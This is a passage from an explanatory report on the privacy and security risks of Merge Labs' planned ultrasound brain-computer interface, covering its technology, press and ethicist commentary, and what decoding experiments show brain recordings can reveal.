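# Neural privacy and security concerns about Merge Labs and its planned AI-brain interface

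## What Merge Labs plans to build and how it would work

Merge Labs is an American company that wants to connect the human brain to artificial intelligence. It works on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which measure brain activity and turn it into commands or text for a computer, and may also stimulate the brain. The best-known BCI company, Elon Musk's Neuralink, uses a robot to place electrodes in the brains of paralysed people, who can then control a computer by thought. Merge intends to use ultrasound and engineered proteins instead, and hopes to reach the general public as well as patients.

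Commentators have objected that such a device could expose a person's neural data (information obtained by measuring nervous system activity) and that attackers might break into the device. Because no such device exists yet, any judgement of these objections has to start from what the company has announced and the current state of the underlying methods.

### The January 2026 launch

Merge came out of secrecy on 15 January 2026, and Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reported that day that it had raised $252 million. The money came from a seed round, a young company's first substantial sale of shares. Core Memory's interview with the founders, *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, gives the fullest account of the plan and names OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell among the investors.

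Three of the six co-founders are scientists. Mikhail Shapiro is a professor of chemical and medical engineering at Caltech. Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman helped found Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that builds ultrasound BCIs for research. The other three are Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig. These three know one another through Tools for Humanity and its World project, a global identity-verification system that Blania runs and Altman backs.

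OpenAI said in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it joined the seed round and will work with Merge on "scientific foundation models and other frontier tools", large AI models meant to speed up the research. It gave no figure for its stake. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI made the largest investment in the round, according to Built In's *Sam Altman’s Merge Labs Receives Backing From OpenAI*. TechInformed cited press reports of a valuation of about $850 million. OpenAI says Altman co-founded Merge "in a personal capacity". He did not plan to invest his own money, according to a Financial Times report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

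OpenAI's chief executive helped start Merge Labs, and OpenAI then invested in it. This overlap matters for privacy because OpenAI could end up as a shareholder in the device maker, a supplier of its software and the company the device connects to. OpenAI's investment statement does not mention neural data or who would hold them. The only reference to privacy in Merge's launch text is a promise that the technology will be "privacy preserving", with no explanation of how.

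The founders told Core Memory that they would begin with medical trials on patients in need, and that the technology is ultimately meant for everyone. Norman said that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", so a technology that restores a lost function could later add a new one. Altman has been more specific about what a healthy customer might want. Before the launch, Landymore quoted him in *Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves* as saying he would "like to be able to think something and have ChatGPT respond to it".

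### The path of a signal

A thought that reached ChatGPT in this way would pass through several machines, and several companies could keep a copy of something along the route. Merge has not published a design, but BCIs share a general layout:

1. A sensor in or on the head records a physical signal, such as a voltage or an echo. Electronics beside it clean and compress the signal and may hold a short stretch in memory. Anyone with the device in hand could try to extract what it stores.
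2. The device sends the signal to a phone or laptop, often by radio. The recording may stay there as a file, within reach of the device maker's app and of anyone who has taken over the phone.
3. A decoder, the trained model that turns recorded brain signals into an estimate of what a person intends, says or perceives, produces an output such as a cursor movement or a line of text. It can run on the headset, on the phone or on the maker's servers. If it runs on the servers, the maker receives the recordings and can keep them.
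4. An application acts on the output. Its developer gets the command or the text, and needs nothing more.
5. The application may forward that text to a remote server, for example one that runs a large language model. The AI company and its hosting provider can then store the text together with the reply.

A recording can reveal more than the text decoded from it. The text contains only what one decoder estimated at the time, but a company that keeps the recording can run a better decoder on it years later. It could then infer things, such as a mood or an illness, that nobody could infer when the user agreed to the collection. A privacy promise that covers only the text would leave the recording unprotected.

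Conduit, another start-up, provides an example of these stages. It is training models to turn non-invasive brain recordings into text, and *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes an imagined working morning in 2027 with its product. A headband connects to a laptop over Bluetooth. Conduit's model decodes the wearer's thoughts in ten-second pieces, and an "auto-send" setting passes each result to an OpenAI agent to carry out. The wearer then goes to make coffee and briefly recalls what to say to a job candidate at lunch. The agent receives that thought too and starts preparing for the conversation.

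Bashkansky, who works for Conduit, presents the coffee scene as an example of convenience. It also illustrates the privacy problem, because the wearer never decided to send that thought. In the scenario for 2030, AI companies train their models to accept Conduit's encoded representations without converting them to text. The AI provider would then receive something closer to the brain signal than a typed request is. None of this is evidence about Merge's design, but fulfilling Altman's wish would require a similar route from brain to AI.

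Partway along that route, Merge would need software that OpenAI has described as "AI operating systems" able to "interpret intent, adapt to individuals, and operate reliably with limited and noisy signals". A noisy signal may fit several words or commands equally well. A model trained on how people talk can pick the most likely one, much as a phone keyboard predicts the next word, and its predictions improve when it has information about the person and the task. The decoder that Conduit imagines would work this way, using predictions about language and about what the wearer might say.

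The model predicts part of the output, so it could display a fluent sentence that the user never had in mind. Software that adapts to individual users must also keep data about each of them, such as past recordings or a decoder fitted to their brain. OpenAI's statement does not specify where this data would be stored.

### Ultrasound and molecular reporters

Merge's first line of research combines two methods. One is functional ultrasound, which uses sound waves to track changes in blood flow as an indirect measure of brain activity. A probe sends pulses into the head, and red blood cells scatter some of the sound back. A computer turns the echoes into maps of blood flow and volume, then compares successive maps. Norman explained in a Caltech article that active neurons use more oxygen and other resources, which the bloodstream resupplies. A local change in flow is therefore a sign that nearby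 neurons have changed their activity.

Ultrasound's attraction is that it can cover far more of the brain than electrodes can. Electrodes reach a few millimetres into the brain and detect only the neurons around them, whereas ultrasound can reach many centimetres deep. Norman told Core Memory that it still preserves detail down to a hundred microns, a tenth of a millimetre. According to Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), a post by a company that works on a similar interface, a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, while ultrasound could record a million separate points, each less than a millimetre across. Aleph has a product to promote, but Merge makes the same physical argument. Broad coverage also affects privacy, because a whole-brain recorder would collect activity from regions unrelated to the task the user bought it for. An implant in the motor cortex,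 the area that controls movement, mostly picks up signals about movement.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on blood flow, which responds to neural activity with a delay and reflects the combined demand of many cells. A Nature news report from February 2026 raised this point. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'* also described the measure as indirect and relatively slow, which it said "makes it impossible to read the patient's intentions in real time".

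That wording is too strong. In experiments on monkeys in 2021 and 2023, researchers decoded an intended action from ultrasound data before the animal could carry it out, according to a second article from Caltech, where Shapiro has his lab. A better reading of the objection is that blood flow can reveal a simple, slowly changing intention but is too slow to track individual neurons, and probably too slow to track fluent speech.

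Merge's proposed remedy is to use molecular reporters, engineered proteins that make a cell's activity visible to ultrasound. Biologists have long used fluorescent proteins to light up cells in laboratory animals, but light does not travel far through tissue. Shapiro's group has been developing what he calls "the ultrasound analog of those things", and Research & Development World described the group's gene-encoded "acoustic reporter" cells in October 2025. With a reporter inside the neuron, the device would no longer depend on blood flow alone. Norman expects "much higher fidelity than ultrasound by itself".

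Getting the proteins into neurons is the part of Merge's plan furthest from a consumer product, and the company has not said how it would do it. Core Memory presumes a gene therapy, in which a carrier would bring genetic instructions into the cells so that they make the protein themselves. No current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and making a sufficient dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, if not far more. The treatment might also be hard to undo, since a customer who loses trust in the company could not remove an added gene from brain cells as easily as they could take off a headset.

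### Read access and write access

Everything so far concerns read access, the ability to record brain activity. Write access is the ability to change that activity by stimulation. It adds a risk beyond someone learning about the user, because the stimulation might also affect the user directly, whether someone intends it or a fault causes it.

Merge wants its interface to both read brain activity and change it. WIRED's *OpenAI Invests in Sam Altman’s New Brain-Tech Startup Merge Labs* (2026) quotes the company's website as describing technologies that "transmit and receive information" by ultrasound. Shapiro told Core Memory that ultrasound could potentially "modulate the activity inside of the brain". According to Il Sole 24 Ore, when several beams meet at one point, they change the pressure around the cells there and alter how often they fire. The stimulation experiments address how strong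 and reliable such effects are in people.

Delivering genes to cells could make the effect more selective. *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* (Rice, 2025) defines sonogenetics as using focused ultrasound to control cells that gene delivery has made responsive to it, and names Merge as a company that may be using the method. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Nature also reported that Merge had hinted at combining ultrasound with gene delivery. Sonogenetics faces the same obstacle as the molecular reporters, which is the need for safe and durable gene delivery.

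A designer can leave the stimulating parts out of a recording device that uses electrodes or light. Recording and stimulation are harder to separate with ultrasound, because an imaging probe already sends sound into the head. Forest Neurotech's *Ultrasound Technology* describes Forest 1, the scanner that Aflalo and Norman's former organisation built, as smaller than a key fob and capable of both imaging and neuromodulation (changing the activity of nerve cells, here with sound). A buyer could not tell by looking at a later Merge device whether it could only read brain activity, because that would depend on limits in its electronics and software as well as on the company's intentions.

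### What "without surgery" means

Merge Labs says it will "avoid implants into brain tissue", in a passage quoted by WIRED, but a device could meet that promise and still sit inside the skull. Some coverage of the launch gave the impression that the device would need no operation. Built In, for example, wrote of "noninvasive technology".

The founders' interview also describes an early device that might rest on top of the dura, the protective membrane around the brain, and an external device that might follow "one day". The dura lies beneath the skull, so a surgeon would have to open the bone to put anything there. Il Sole 24 Ore likewise places the sensors just below the skull. This is still a real improvement on electrodes that penetrate the brain, because the tissue and the dura stay intact and the risk of infection falls, as one of the Caltech researchers pointed out. But few healthy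 people are likely to want surgery for faster access to a chatbot.

The adult skull blocks and distorts ultrasound, so the Caltech team worked with people who had part of their skull replaced by a "window" of sound-transparent material. Such windows are already sold commercially. Imaging Technology News' *Longeviti Introduces Brain Ultrasound Interface* (2026) reports that Longeviti, a maker of skull implants, launched a system in July 2026 that combines them with bedside ultrasound and AI for patients recovering from neurosurgery. Because these patients needed an operation anyway, they are natural first participants for a company like Merge, but their willingness to take part would be a poor guide to what the public would accept.

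Other groups are trying to image the brain through the intact skull. *Towards Transcranial Functional Ultrasound Imaging Through the Adult Skull* (Vienneau, Weeks and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a proof of concept in adults without contrast agents, which are substances that strengthen the echo. In June 2026, Aleph published a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, also taken through the skull but with microbubbles as a contrast agent. The image shows anatomy, and nobody decoded thoughts or intentions from it.

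Bridge Neurotech is a step closer to a wearable product. Its founder, Will Biederman, also co-founded Forest Neurotech and led work there on a miniature scanner. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that in October 2026 the company was enrolling volunteers in California for its first human study. Participants, who can be healthy adults or people with certain skull implants, perform simple tasks while the device measures their brain activity. If the study succeeds, the skull may prove a smaller obstacle than it seemed when Merge launched. But an external scanner would remove only one of the procedures in Merge's plan. The molecular reporters would still have to enter the brain, and a product that requires gene therapy is a medical intervention even without surgery.

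### How far away it is

Merge's launch text gives a timeline of decades, and Blania told Core Memory that "there's still a lot of scientific risk" and that the work would probably take many years. The Nature report, as summarized by Il Sole 24 Ore, also predicts that the technology will take decades. In a 2017 essay that Research & Development World cited, Altman guessed that humans and machines would merge sometime between 2025 and 2075.

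The company has released little since January. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026), which tracks 31 companies, still listed the seed round as Merge's only financing when its editors reviewed the entry on 25 November 2026. The entry lists no regulatory milestones, though the index records them for Neuralink and some other companies. The index describes its coverage as partial, so the lack of later financing or milestones is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Constantin's October account that the company was still building its interface.

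Job advertisements give a rough idea of the work under way. An undated listing, Built In's *Merge Labs*, puts the staff at 32. The company was seeking someone to grow neurons in culture and a scientist to study whether engineered proteins provoke the immune system, an early question for anyone who plans to put new proteins into people. Another vacancy on Built In was for automated laboratory pipelines to serve molecular engineering, neuroscience and BCI research. Merge also wanted its first full-time IT employee, to manage accounts, computers and networks. If the company starts human trials, it will keep participants' recordings on systems like these long before it has anything to sell, though the post is no guide to the security of a future device.

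## What press coverage and commentators warned about

Most journalists covered Merge's launch as a story about money and Sam Altman's rivalry with Elon Musk. The warnings about brain data came mainly from other writers, including ethicists, a medical journal and a non-profit that writes for investors. Many of them were writing about BCIs in general, and some wrote before Merge had announced anything. Between them, they gave four warnings: companies will collect and sell brain data, AI will infer things users never meant to disclose, intruders will steal the data, and intruders or the company itself will gain remote access to the brain.

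### What the launch reports covered

Five launch reports give a fair idea of what readers learned in January 2026. SiliconANGLE described the funding and the ultrasound technology, and Core Memory interviewed the founders. Digital Watch's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs to advance brain-computer interfaces* summarised OpenAI's statement. The culture magazine Dazed ran a mocking question-and-answer piece by Waite (2026), *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s plan to put AI inside our minds*. Alicia Shapiro wrote *OpenAI Invests in Merge Labs to Advance Brain–Computer Interfaces and Human–AI Interaction* for the news site AiNews with help from ChatGPT.

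None of the five discusses the privacy or security of brain data. The omission is most surprising at Digital Watch, which specialises in digital policy. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, also left out security altogether when it reported the plans on 13 August, before the launch. Its article, *Battle for the Brain! OpenAI and Sam Altman launch Merge Labs* (2025), covers the valuation, the investors and the feud with Musk.

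Other outlets chose the same angle. On launch day, Padmanabhan (2026) wrote in Business Today's *OpenAI backs Sam Altman’s brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs* that the deal "sharpens his rivalry with Elon Musk". Built In led with the rift between the two men a day later. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* ranked Merge as the second-best-funded American BCI effort, after Neuralink, and stressed that the research was at an early stage.

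Bloomberg reported that Silicon Valley investors expect AI so advanced that people will be "willing — and perhaps compelled" to augment their brains, but it gave no evidence that this will happen. Compulsion would weaken any privacy protection that relies on consent, because someone who needs the device to keep a job cannot easily refuse its data terms.

None of the five launch reports contains the phrases "neural hacking", "remote access" or "strict oversight", and no established outlet seems to have used them about Merge at the time. They summarize worries that other writers expressed in different words, so quoting them as the press's verdict would be misleading.

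Reporters had no device to examine, so the lack of privacy coverage tells us something about newsroom priorities and very little about the risk.

### Circular investment and the "remote control"

The sharpest criticism at the launch came from TechCrunch and concerned corporate governance. As Alicia Shapiro recounts, TechCrunch questioned how value and influence circulate when the same people and organisations are on both sides of a deal. It suggested that Merge could become a "remote control" for OpenAI's software. If the interface succeeded, people would use OpenAI's systems more, which would justify the investment. Tools from the company Altman runs would also have helped raise the value of a start-up he co-founded.

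TechCrunch described the deal as part of a pattern in which the OpenAI Startup Fund has backed other companies with ties to Altman, including Red Queen Bio, Rain AI and Harvey, and OpenAI has signed commercial agreements with the energy companies Helion and Oklo. Before the launch, Landymore had predicted questions about "circular AI dealmaking". Waite joked that he would not speculate about the ethics because he did not want an email from the legal team.

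By "remote control," TechCrunch meant a device with which the user operates OpenAI's software. In a discussion of brain security, readers could easily misread the phrase to mean that OpenAI would control the user.

The argument also needs a further step to apply to privacy. A company that earns more whenever people use an interface has a reason to encourage constant use, which produces more recordings. This step is plausible, but Alicia Shapiro does not include it in her account of TechCrunch's case. She adds her own related point that whoever controls the interface influences which options users see and who takes the blame when something goes wrong.

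Waite and Landymore mentioned the eye scans that Altman's World project collects. Material Tech, a newsletter for investors, added that several countries had suspended the eye-scanning business over privacy and data protection. These suspensions are the most concrete fact in the coverage about the founders' record, and they are relevant because Blania and Herbig are keeping their jobs at Tools for Humanity while they build Merge. But they involve a different company and a different kind of data, so they don't show what Merge would do with brain recordings.

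Some later critics focused more on who would benefit than on data. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an essay in The Nation, Torres (2026) challenged Altman's old idea that humanity might survive superintelligent AI by merging with it. Torres asked who would own the computers that hold digital minds, and predicted that the very rich would keep everyone else out. These concerns apply to uploading a mind to a computer, which is far more speculative than Merge's ultrasound interface.

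### Collecting and selling brain data

*Tech oligarchs on the brain*, a January 2026 editorial in the Journal of the Norwegian Medical Association, makes the fullest case for this claim. The title plays on *tekoligark*, the Norwegian Language Council's word of the year for 2025, which means a member of a small, extremely wealthy elite with near-total control over digital technology.

The editorial bases its warning about brain data on experience with social media. The owners of Facebook, Instagram and X harvest data on what people do online and offline, and gain profit and political influence from it. Technology billionaires now want more direct access to the nervous system, according to the editorial, which names Neuralink, Merge Labs and Synchron, an implant company that Jeff Bezos co-owns. It argues that society failed to restrain such people over social media and must not let them own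 data from the brain as well.

Unlike most of the coverage, the editorial gives references. It cites a 2024 survey in which 29 of 30 American neurotechnology companies set no limit on the neural data they could collect. The editorial also mentions a 2023 Apple patent for earphones that could monitor brain activity, and a wristband that Meta launched in autumn 2025 for controlling AI with small wrist movements. These examples make it reasonable to expect large consumer companies to be interested in neural data. They are weaker evidence about whether companies would sell that data, and no evidence about Merge, which has no users whose data it could sell.

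The editorial groups Merge with companies that specialise in brain implants, although Merge plans to keep its device out of brain tissue. This mistake hardly affects an argument about ownership, but it matters more when judging what the device could reveal, because results from electrodes inside the brain may not apply to ultrasound.

Komando (2026), in *Musk wants a chip in your skull*, made the same comparison for a popular audience that September. Komando, an American radio host who writes about consumer technology, has twice interviewed Neuralink's first well-known patient. She welcomes implants for paralysed people but objects to who owns the technology. She writes that people gave technology companies their attention and data and got addictive feeds and intrusive advertising in return, and that the companies now want "the last private room". She argues from experience with other products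 and cites no case of a company selling brain data.

Two more general articles discuss who might buy brain data and whether anything would stop the sale. Columbia News' *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns* describes hypothetical cases in which employers use brain data in hiring and insurers use it to set premiums or refuse care. Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?* reports that most firms can use the data as they please and may sell it. This claim is easier to check because it depends on company terms and existing law.

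A BCI cannot work without recording brain activity, so there is little dispute about collecting the data. The open questions are how much of that data a company keeps after the device has used it, and who else receives it.

### Inferring what users never meant to disclose

The Norwegian editorial bases this claim on published research. It cites experiments that used brain implants and AI to reconstruct words and sentences, and others that used EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, to reconstruct mental images. It also cites brain-imaging studies that showed some potential to detect sexual orientation and political ideology.

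The editorial goes well beyond the studies it cites. It suggests, without giving a source, that decoding subconscious processes could be technically achievable "within a few years". It closes with a 2023 warning from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, that neurotechnology could reveal people's identity, emotions and innermost fears. UNESCO's standing makes the warning worth taking seriously, but it is not experimental evidence. Whether a wearable or ultrasound device could reveal these things depends on how the experiments worked and how much help they needed from the participants.

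In Scientific American, two ethicists, Marcello Ienca and Nita Farahany of Duke University, raise a narrower concern that is harder to dismiss, about companies that combine neural data with other digital information about the same person. Such a company might infer someone's mental health or political allegiance even if the brain recording alone would not reveal it. The company could then sell the conclusion, and the buyer could use it to discriminate against that person or manipulate them.

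A company could infer private information from brain data without decoding anyone's thoughts. A recording that shows only a rise in attention means little by itself, but it means more to a company that knows which political advertisement was on the screen. Merge's ties to OpenAI add to this concern because many people's ChatGPT conversations already contain personal information that would help to interpret a brain signal. Neither company has said that it would combine brain data with ChatGPT conversations.

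### Stealing the data

Open MIC, the non-profit behind Material Tech, warned of "unauthorized access to or misuse of sensitive neural data" three months before Merge's launch, in an article that names the company, "Are We Ready for 'the Merge?'" (2 October 2025). The wording could cover a criminal who breaks into a server, an employee who looks at recordings without permission, or a company that uses the data for a new purpose, each of which needs a different defence.

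The article gives no example of an attack and attributes its call for legal protection to unnamed "experts". Its purpose was to alert investors to business risks, including liability. If a BCI carries out an action, it may be hard to decide how far the user is responsible, and the company could end up in court. An intruder who could alter commands would make that problem worse, although Open MIC does not develop the point.

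Open MIC also suggests that AlterEgo, a start-up with links to MIT, might avoid some of the concerns. AlterEgo's wearable detects faint nerve and muscle signals in the face and throat when a person silently forms words, and the company presents its decision not to decode thought directly as a privacy safeguard. This limits what the device can pick up, so it reduces the risk of inference more than the risk of theft, because someone could still steal the decoded words.

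Columbia News is more specific about motive, describing a malicious third party or foreign power that acquires brain data and decodes it to pressure or blackmail someone. This is the beginning of a threat model, which sets out who might attack a system, what they can reach and what they want. Columbia News identifies the attacker and the aim, but doesn't explain how the attacker would get the data or whether the recordings would contain anything useful for blackmail.

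An entry in the online AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives a more cautious assessment. *AI-Enabled Brain-Computer Interfaces Advance, Raising Future Risks* covers Neuralink and Sabi, a start-up that makes EEG wearables. It classifies their devices as a hazard with plausible risks to privacy and safety, but records no harm. An AI system generated the entry, and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

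### Remote access to the brain

This is the most alarming of the four claims and the one the coverage supports least. The Norwegian editorial says that once a device can record from the brain, it "may also be possible" to send information back. It notes that Neuralink and other companies openly pursue two-way communication, and cites UNESCO on the possibility of manipulating structures in the brain. The editorial is concerned about the power of the companies themselves and does not mention hackers.

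Farahany came closer to Merge's actual plans in *The Tech Titans Are Coming for Your Brain*, published on 20 August 2025. Citing several press reports, she described a combination of gene therapy and an implanted ultrasound device that could "detect and modulate activity" in the modified cells. Merge's later statements fit the general idea, but intending to stimulate the brain is far from being able to control what someone thinks or does.

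Altman himself expressed some reserve before the launch. "Maybe I want read-only," Landymore quotes him as saying. "That seems like a reasonable thing." A read-only device would remove the most direct route to altering the brain. But Altman was only mentioning his own preference in passing, and the plans Merge later announced went beyond read-only.

### Who asked for oversight, and what they wanted

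The Norwegian editorial calls for urgent national and international regulation, especially on who owns data from the brain. It refers to proposed guidelines from UNESCO, the OECD and the World Economic Forum, and says legislation is lagging behind the technology. It does not say who should enforce the rules or what rights ownership would give people. This is a serious gap because if users can sign away their rights by accepting an app's terms, a company could use their recordings as it wishes without owning them.

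Open MIC says neural data should be collected, stored and used only with explicit consent, and repeats the call for revised privacy laws. It also suggests questions for investors to ask companies, such as how they protect users and assess their regulatory risks. Shareholders can ask these questions without waiting for legislation, though they may care more about lawsuits than about privacy.

Ienca and Farahany fear that laws protecting raw recordings will leave companies free to trade in the conclusions they draw from those recordings. Columbia News calls for regulation to prevent dangerous uses of decoded mental activity, and credits the Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, with helping to secure legal protection for brain data in several places.

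Other comments were predictions or general appeals that proposed no particular rule. *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs*, a post on Mischa Dohler's personal blog, predicts that the promise to avoid implants will shift debate towards privacy, consent and fair access, and that regulators will scrutinise the company's claims and trial results. Alicia Shapiro wants transparency and clear boundaries between the linked businesses.

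### The claims to test

The commentary leaves four claims that evidence could support or weaken:

1. **Collection and sale:** companies will keep more brain data than their devices need, and sell or share some of it. The best available evidence is the conduct of companies that already sell such devices, together with the terms they set.
2. **Unwanted inference:** AI will draw reliable conclusions from brain recordings about matters the user did not choose to reveal. Decoding experiments can show how accurate such conclusions are, and whether they require the person's cooperation.
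3. **Theft:** an intruder could take recordings or decoded text from the device, the phone or the company's servers. This calls for security tests on real equipment and records of actual breaches.
4. **Remote access to the brain:** an intruder, or the company, could change a user's brain activity from a distance. For an intruder this takes both a way into the device's controls and a form of stimulation strong enough to have the intended effect. The company would already have the first.

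## What experiments show brain recordings can reveal

The fear that a BCI could expose private thoughts covers three abilities, with very different evidence for each. A device can decode intended output, such as a cursor movement or a sentence the user is trying to produce. It might also decode unintended thought, such as a silent remark the user meant to keep private. A company could also infer a trait or an illness from the recording without decoding any thought. Researchers have made the most progress with intended output, partly because it is the easiest to check. They tell a volunteer what to do or say, then compare the decoder's output with the instruction.

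### Planned movements from ultrasound

The experiments closest to Merge's plan come from Caltech, and both Shapiro and Norman took part in them. In *Single-trial decoding of movement intentions using functional ultrasound neuroimaging* (2021), Norman, Maresca and colleagues trained two monkeys to remember whether a target had flashed on the left or right of a screen. About four seconds later, the monkey looked or moved a joystick towards that side. The researchers had removed a piece of each monkey's skull and placed an ultrasound probe on the dura, above a region that helps to plan movements. They tried to work out the direction from changes in blood volume while the monkey was waiting to move.

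They did this afterwards, from stored recordings. Griggs, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface*, decoded the plans live, again in two monkeys. Each monkey first made 100 real movements to train the decoder. The monkey then kept still, and the decoder's estimate of its plan counted as the move. The live results below come from sessions that also used an earlier day's recordings to train the decoder.

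| Experiment | What the decoder had to tell apart | Correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, stored recordings | Eye movement, left or right | 78.6% | 50% |
| 2021, stored recordings | Hand movement, left or right | 88.5% | 50% |
| 2023, live | Eye movement, left or right | 80.2% in one monkey, 66.8% in the other | 50% |
| 2023, live | Hand movement, left or right (one monkey) | 65% | 50% |
| 2023, live | Eye movement, eight directions (one session, one monkey) | 45% | 12.5% |

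With eight directions, most of the wrong answers for this monkey were next to the correct direction. Results for the other monkey were much worse, with an average error of 71 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses.

The method is slow because it relies on blood flow. In the 2021 experiment, the decoder did no better than chance until about two seconds after the monkey saw the target. The live system had a delay of about 0.8 seconds, and Griggs and colleagues add that the blood response unfolds over seconds. This delay is acceptable for a goal such as "reach left", because a robotic arm can work out the rest of the movement. It is a much bigger problem for speech, where the response to one word is still building when the next word arrives.

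Griggs and colleagues also compare the accuracy with that of EEG, which typically gets 70–90% of similar choices right using electrodes on the scalp. At this stage, ultrasound through an opening in the skull had revealed about as much about a planned movement as EEG can with a removable cap.

A movement decoder may pick up things its user never meant to send. The 2021 decoder correctly recognised 86% of the periods when one monkey was not holding a target in memory, and 89% for the other, so it could detect whether the animal was engaged in the task. The experiment could not distinguish the intention to move from attention to a place on the screen. Norman and colleagues reasonably say that this would not fundamentally change their interpretation, but it would matter a good deal to a user, because people pay attention to many things they don't want to act on.

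The evidence in humans is thinner. *Functional ultrasound imaging of human brain activity* (Rabut, Norman and colleagues, 2024) describes one patient who needed skull reconstruction after a brain injury and received an implant with an ultrasound-transparent window. During the scans, the patient played a connect-the-dots video game and strummed a guitar. The researchers mapped brain activity during both tasks and decoded the activity linked to the game. Charles Liu, a neurosurgeon on the team quoted by Caltech, said the data indicated intentions "while the actions themselves were taken". The experiment shows that the method works in a person, but it revealed nothing hidden, because anyone in the room could have seen those actions.

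Research on language relies mostly on recording methods other than functional ultrasound. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) notes that far fewer brain-to-text studies use functional ultrasound than fMRI, which also tracks blood but requires a large hospital scanner. The results below therefore show what brain recordings can contain, but do not predict how accurate a Merge device would be.

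### The fMRI story decoder

fMRI is ultrasound's closest relative, because both methods infer brain activity from the blood supply. Norman and colleagues rate ultrasound as five to ten times better in resolution and sensitivity, though their probe covered a slice less than half a millimetre thick and an fMRI scanner covers the whole brain. If fMRI can recover language despite its slowness, a slow ultrasound device might too.

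Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, did recover some. They built a decoder for each of three people, who had listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023). An earlier conference abstract, Tang, LeBel and colleagues, in *Semantic decoding of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, explains the method:

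1. A language model proposes many sequences of words that make sense as English.
2. A second model, fitted to that person's brain, predicts the brain activity that each sequence would cause.
3. The decoder compares the predictions with the actual recording and keeps the sequences that match best.

This works despite the slow signal because the decoder doesn't have to identify a single word from a single moment, but the output captures the gist at best. When one participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The decoder also worked to some extent without speech. When participants imagined telling one of five short stories, the researchers could identify the story from the output, and when participants watched silent films, the decoder produced rough descriptions of the events.

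Much of the decoded text is wrong. In the test story, the narrator meets a woman who washes dogs for a living and wants to become a vet. One participant's decoder instead produced text about someone with a doctorate who wanted to teach a new language. Where the story mentioned lawn sprinklers, the decoded text described a man who played guitar and video games for hours. These errors read like ordinary English, so an employer or police officer who saw only the output could not tell the accurate sentences from the invented ones.

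Decoders built from other people's brain data performed substantially worse than those trained on the participant's own. Participants could also block a decoder trained on their own data, for example by naming and imagining animals or silently telling themselves a different story while the recorded one played. When two speakers talked at once, the decoder reconstructed the speech the listener was paying attention to.

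These results show that people in a scanner can resist decoding if they know it is happening and have something else to think about. The results are much less reassuring for a device that people wear all day, because nobody can keep up a mental task like naming animals for that long.

A follow-up study, Tang and Huth's *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (2024), weakened the other protection, the need for long training. The researchers took decoders trained on two people and adapted them to a third, using 70 minutes of the third person's brain recordings. They scored the output by how closely its meaning matched the story. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own data scored 15.3 standard deviations above chance. The adapted decoders scored 9.2 when the person had spent the 70 minutes listening to stories, and 8.3 when the person had watched silent films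 instead.

The film result matters most for consent because the system could decode stories a person heard later, even though they had contributed no language data of their own. Tang and Huth stress that the person still has to cooperate while researchers collect the 70 minutes of recordings, but warn that someone may not realise what their recordings make possible. A user who agreed to wear a headset during films for, say, an entertainment study could unknowingly supply the data needed to decode language.

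When the original decoder appeared, an outside expert told the Science Media Centre (2023) that there was "likely a very long way to go" before anyone need worry about scanners detecting thoughts, citing the small number of participants, the 16 hours of training and the errors. Only the training time has clearly improved since. The scanner remains an obstacle, because it isn't wearable and nobody can use one without knowing it.

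### Speech decoded from implants at home

Implants give by far the best results for decoding intended speech. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with paralysis and severely impaired speech caused by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Surgeons at the University of California, Davis had placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. As he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which English sound he is trying to make, and a language model turns these estimates into likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.

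Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. When he read sentences aloud from a screen as a test, the decoder got more than 99% of the words right. He found mouthing them silently less tiring, and it was faster, but accuracy dropped to 96.5%.

At home, he rated 53.3% of his sentences as completely correct and 26.1% as mostly correct, and he corrected another 12.9% himself. These figures are closer to the test results than they seem. If a decoder gets 96.5% of words right and its errors fall at random, about 30% of ten-word sentences will contain a mistake. He also marked strictly, counting "cat" instead of "cats" as an error.

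This is a remarkable achievement for a man who cannot otherwise speak intelligibly, and the decoder reveals only what he was trying to say. But a device that works this well also collects a lot of personal material. The decoder ran continuously in the background, for up to 19 hours after a single set-up, and produced almost two million words of conversation, email and work. The man could turn on a "privacy mode" when he did not want the system to record, and the researchers could not analyse those periods later. This is a stronger protection than a promise not to look, but he had to remember to turn it on before each private conversation.

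### Inner speech and the imagined password

The same man took part in the most direct test of whether such a device could pick up private thoughts. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether electrodes implanted in the motor cortex of four people also pick up inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves.

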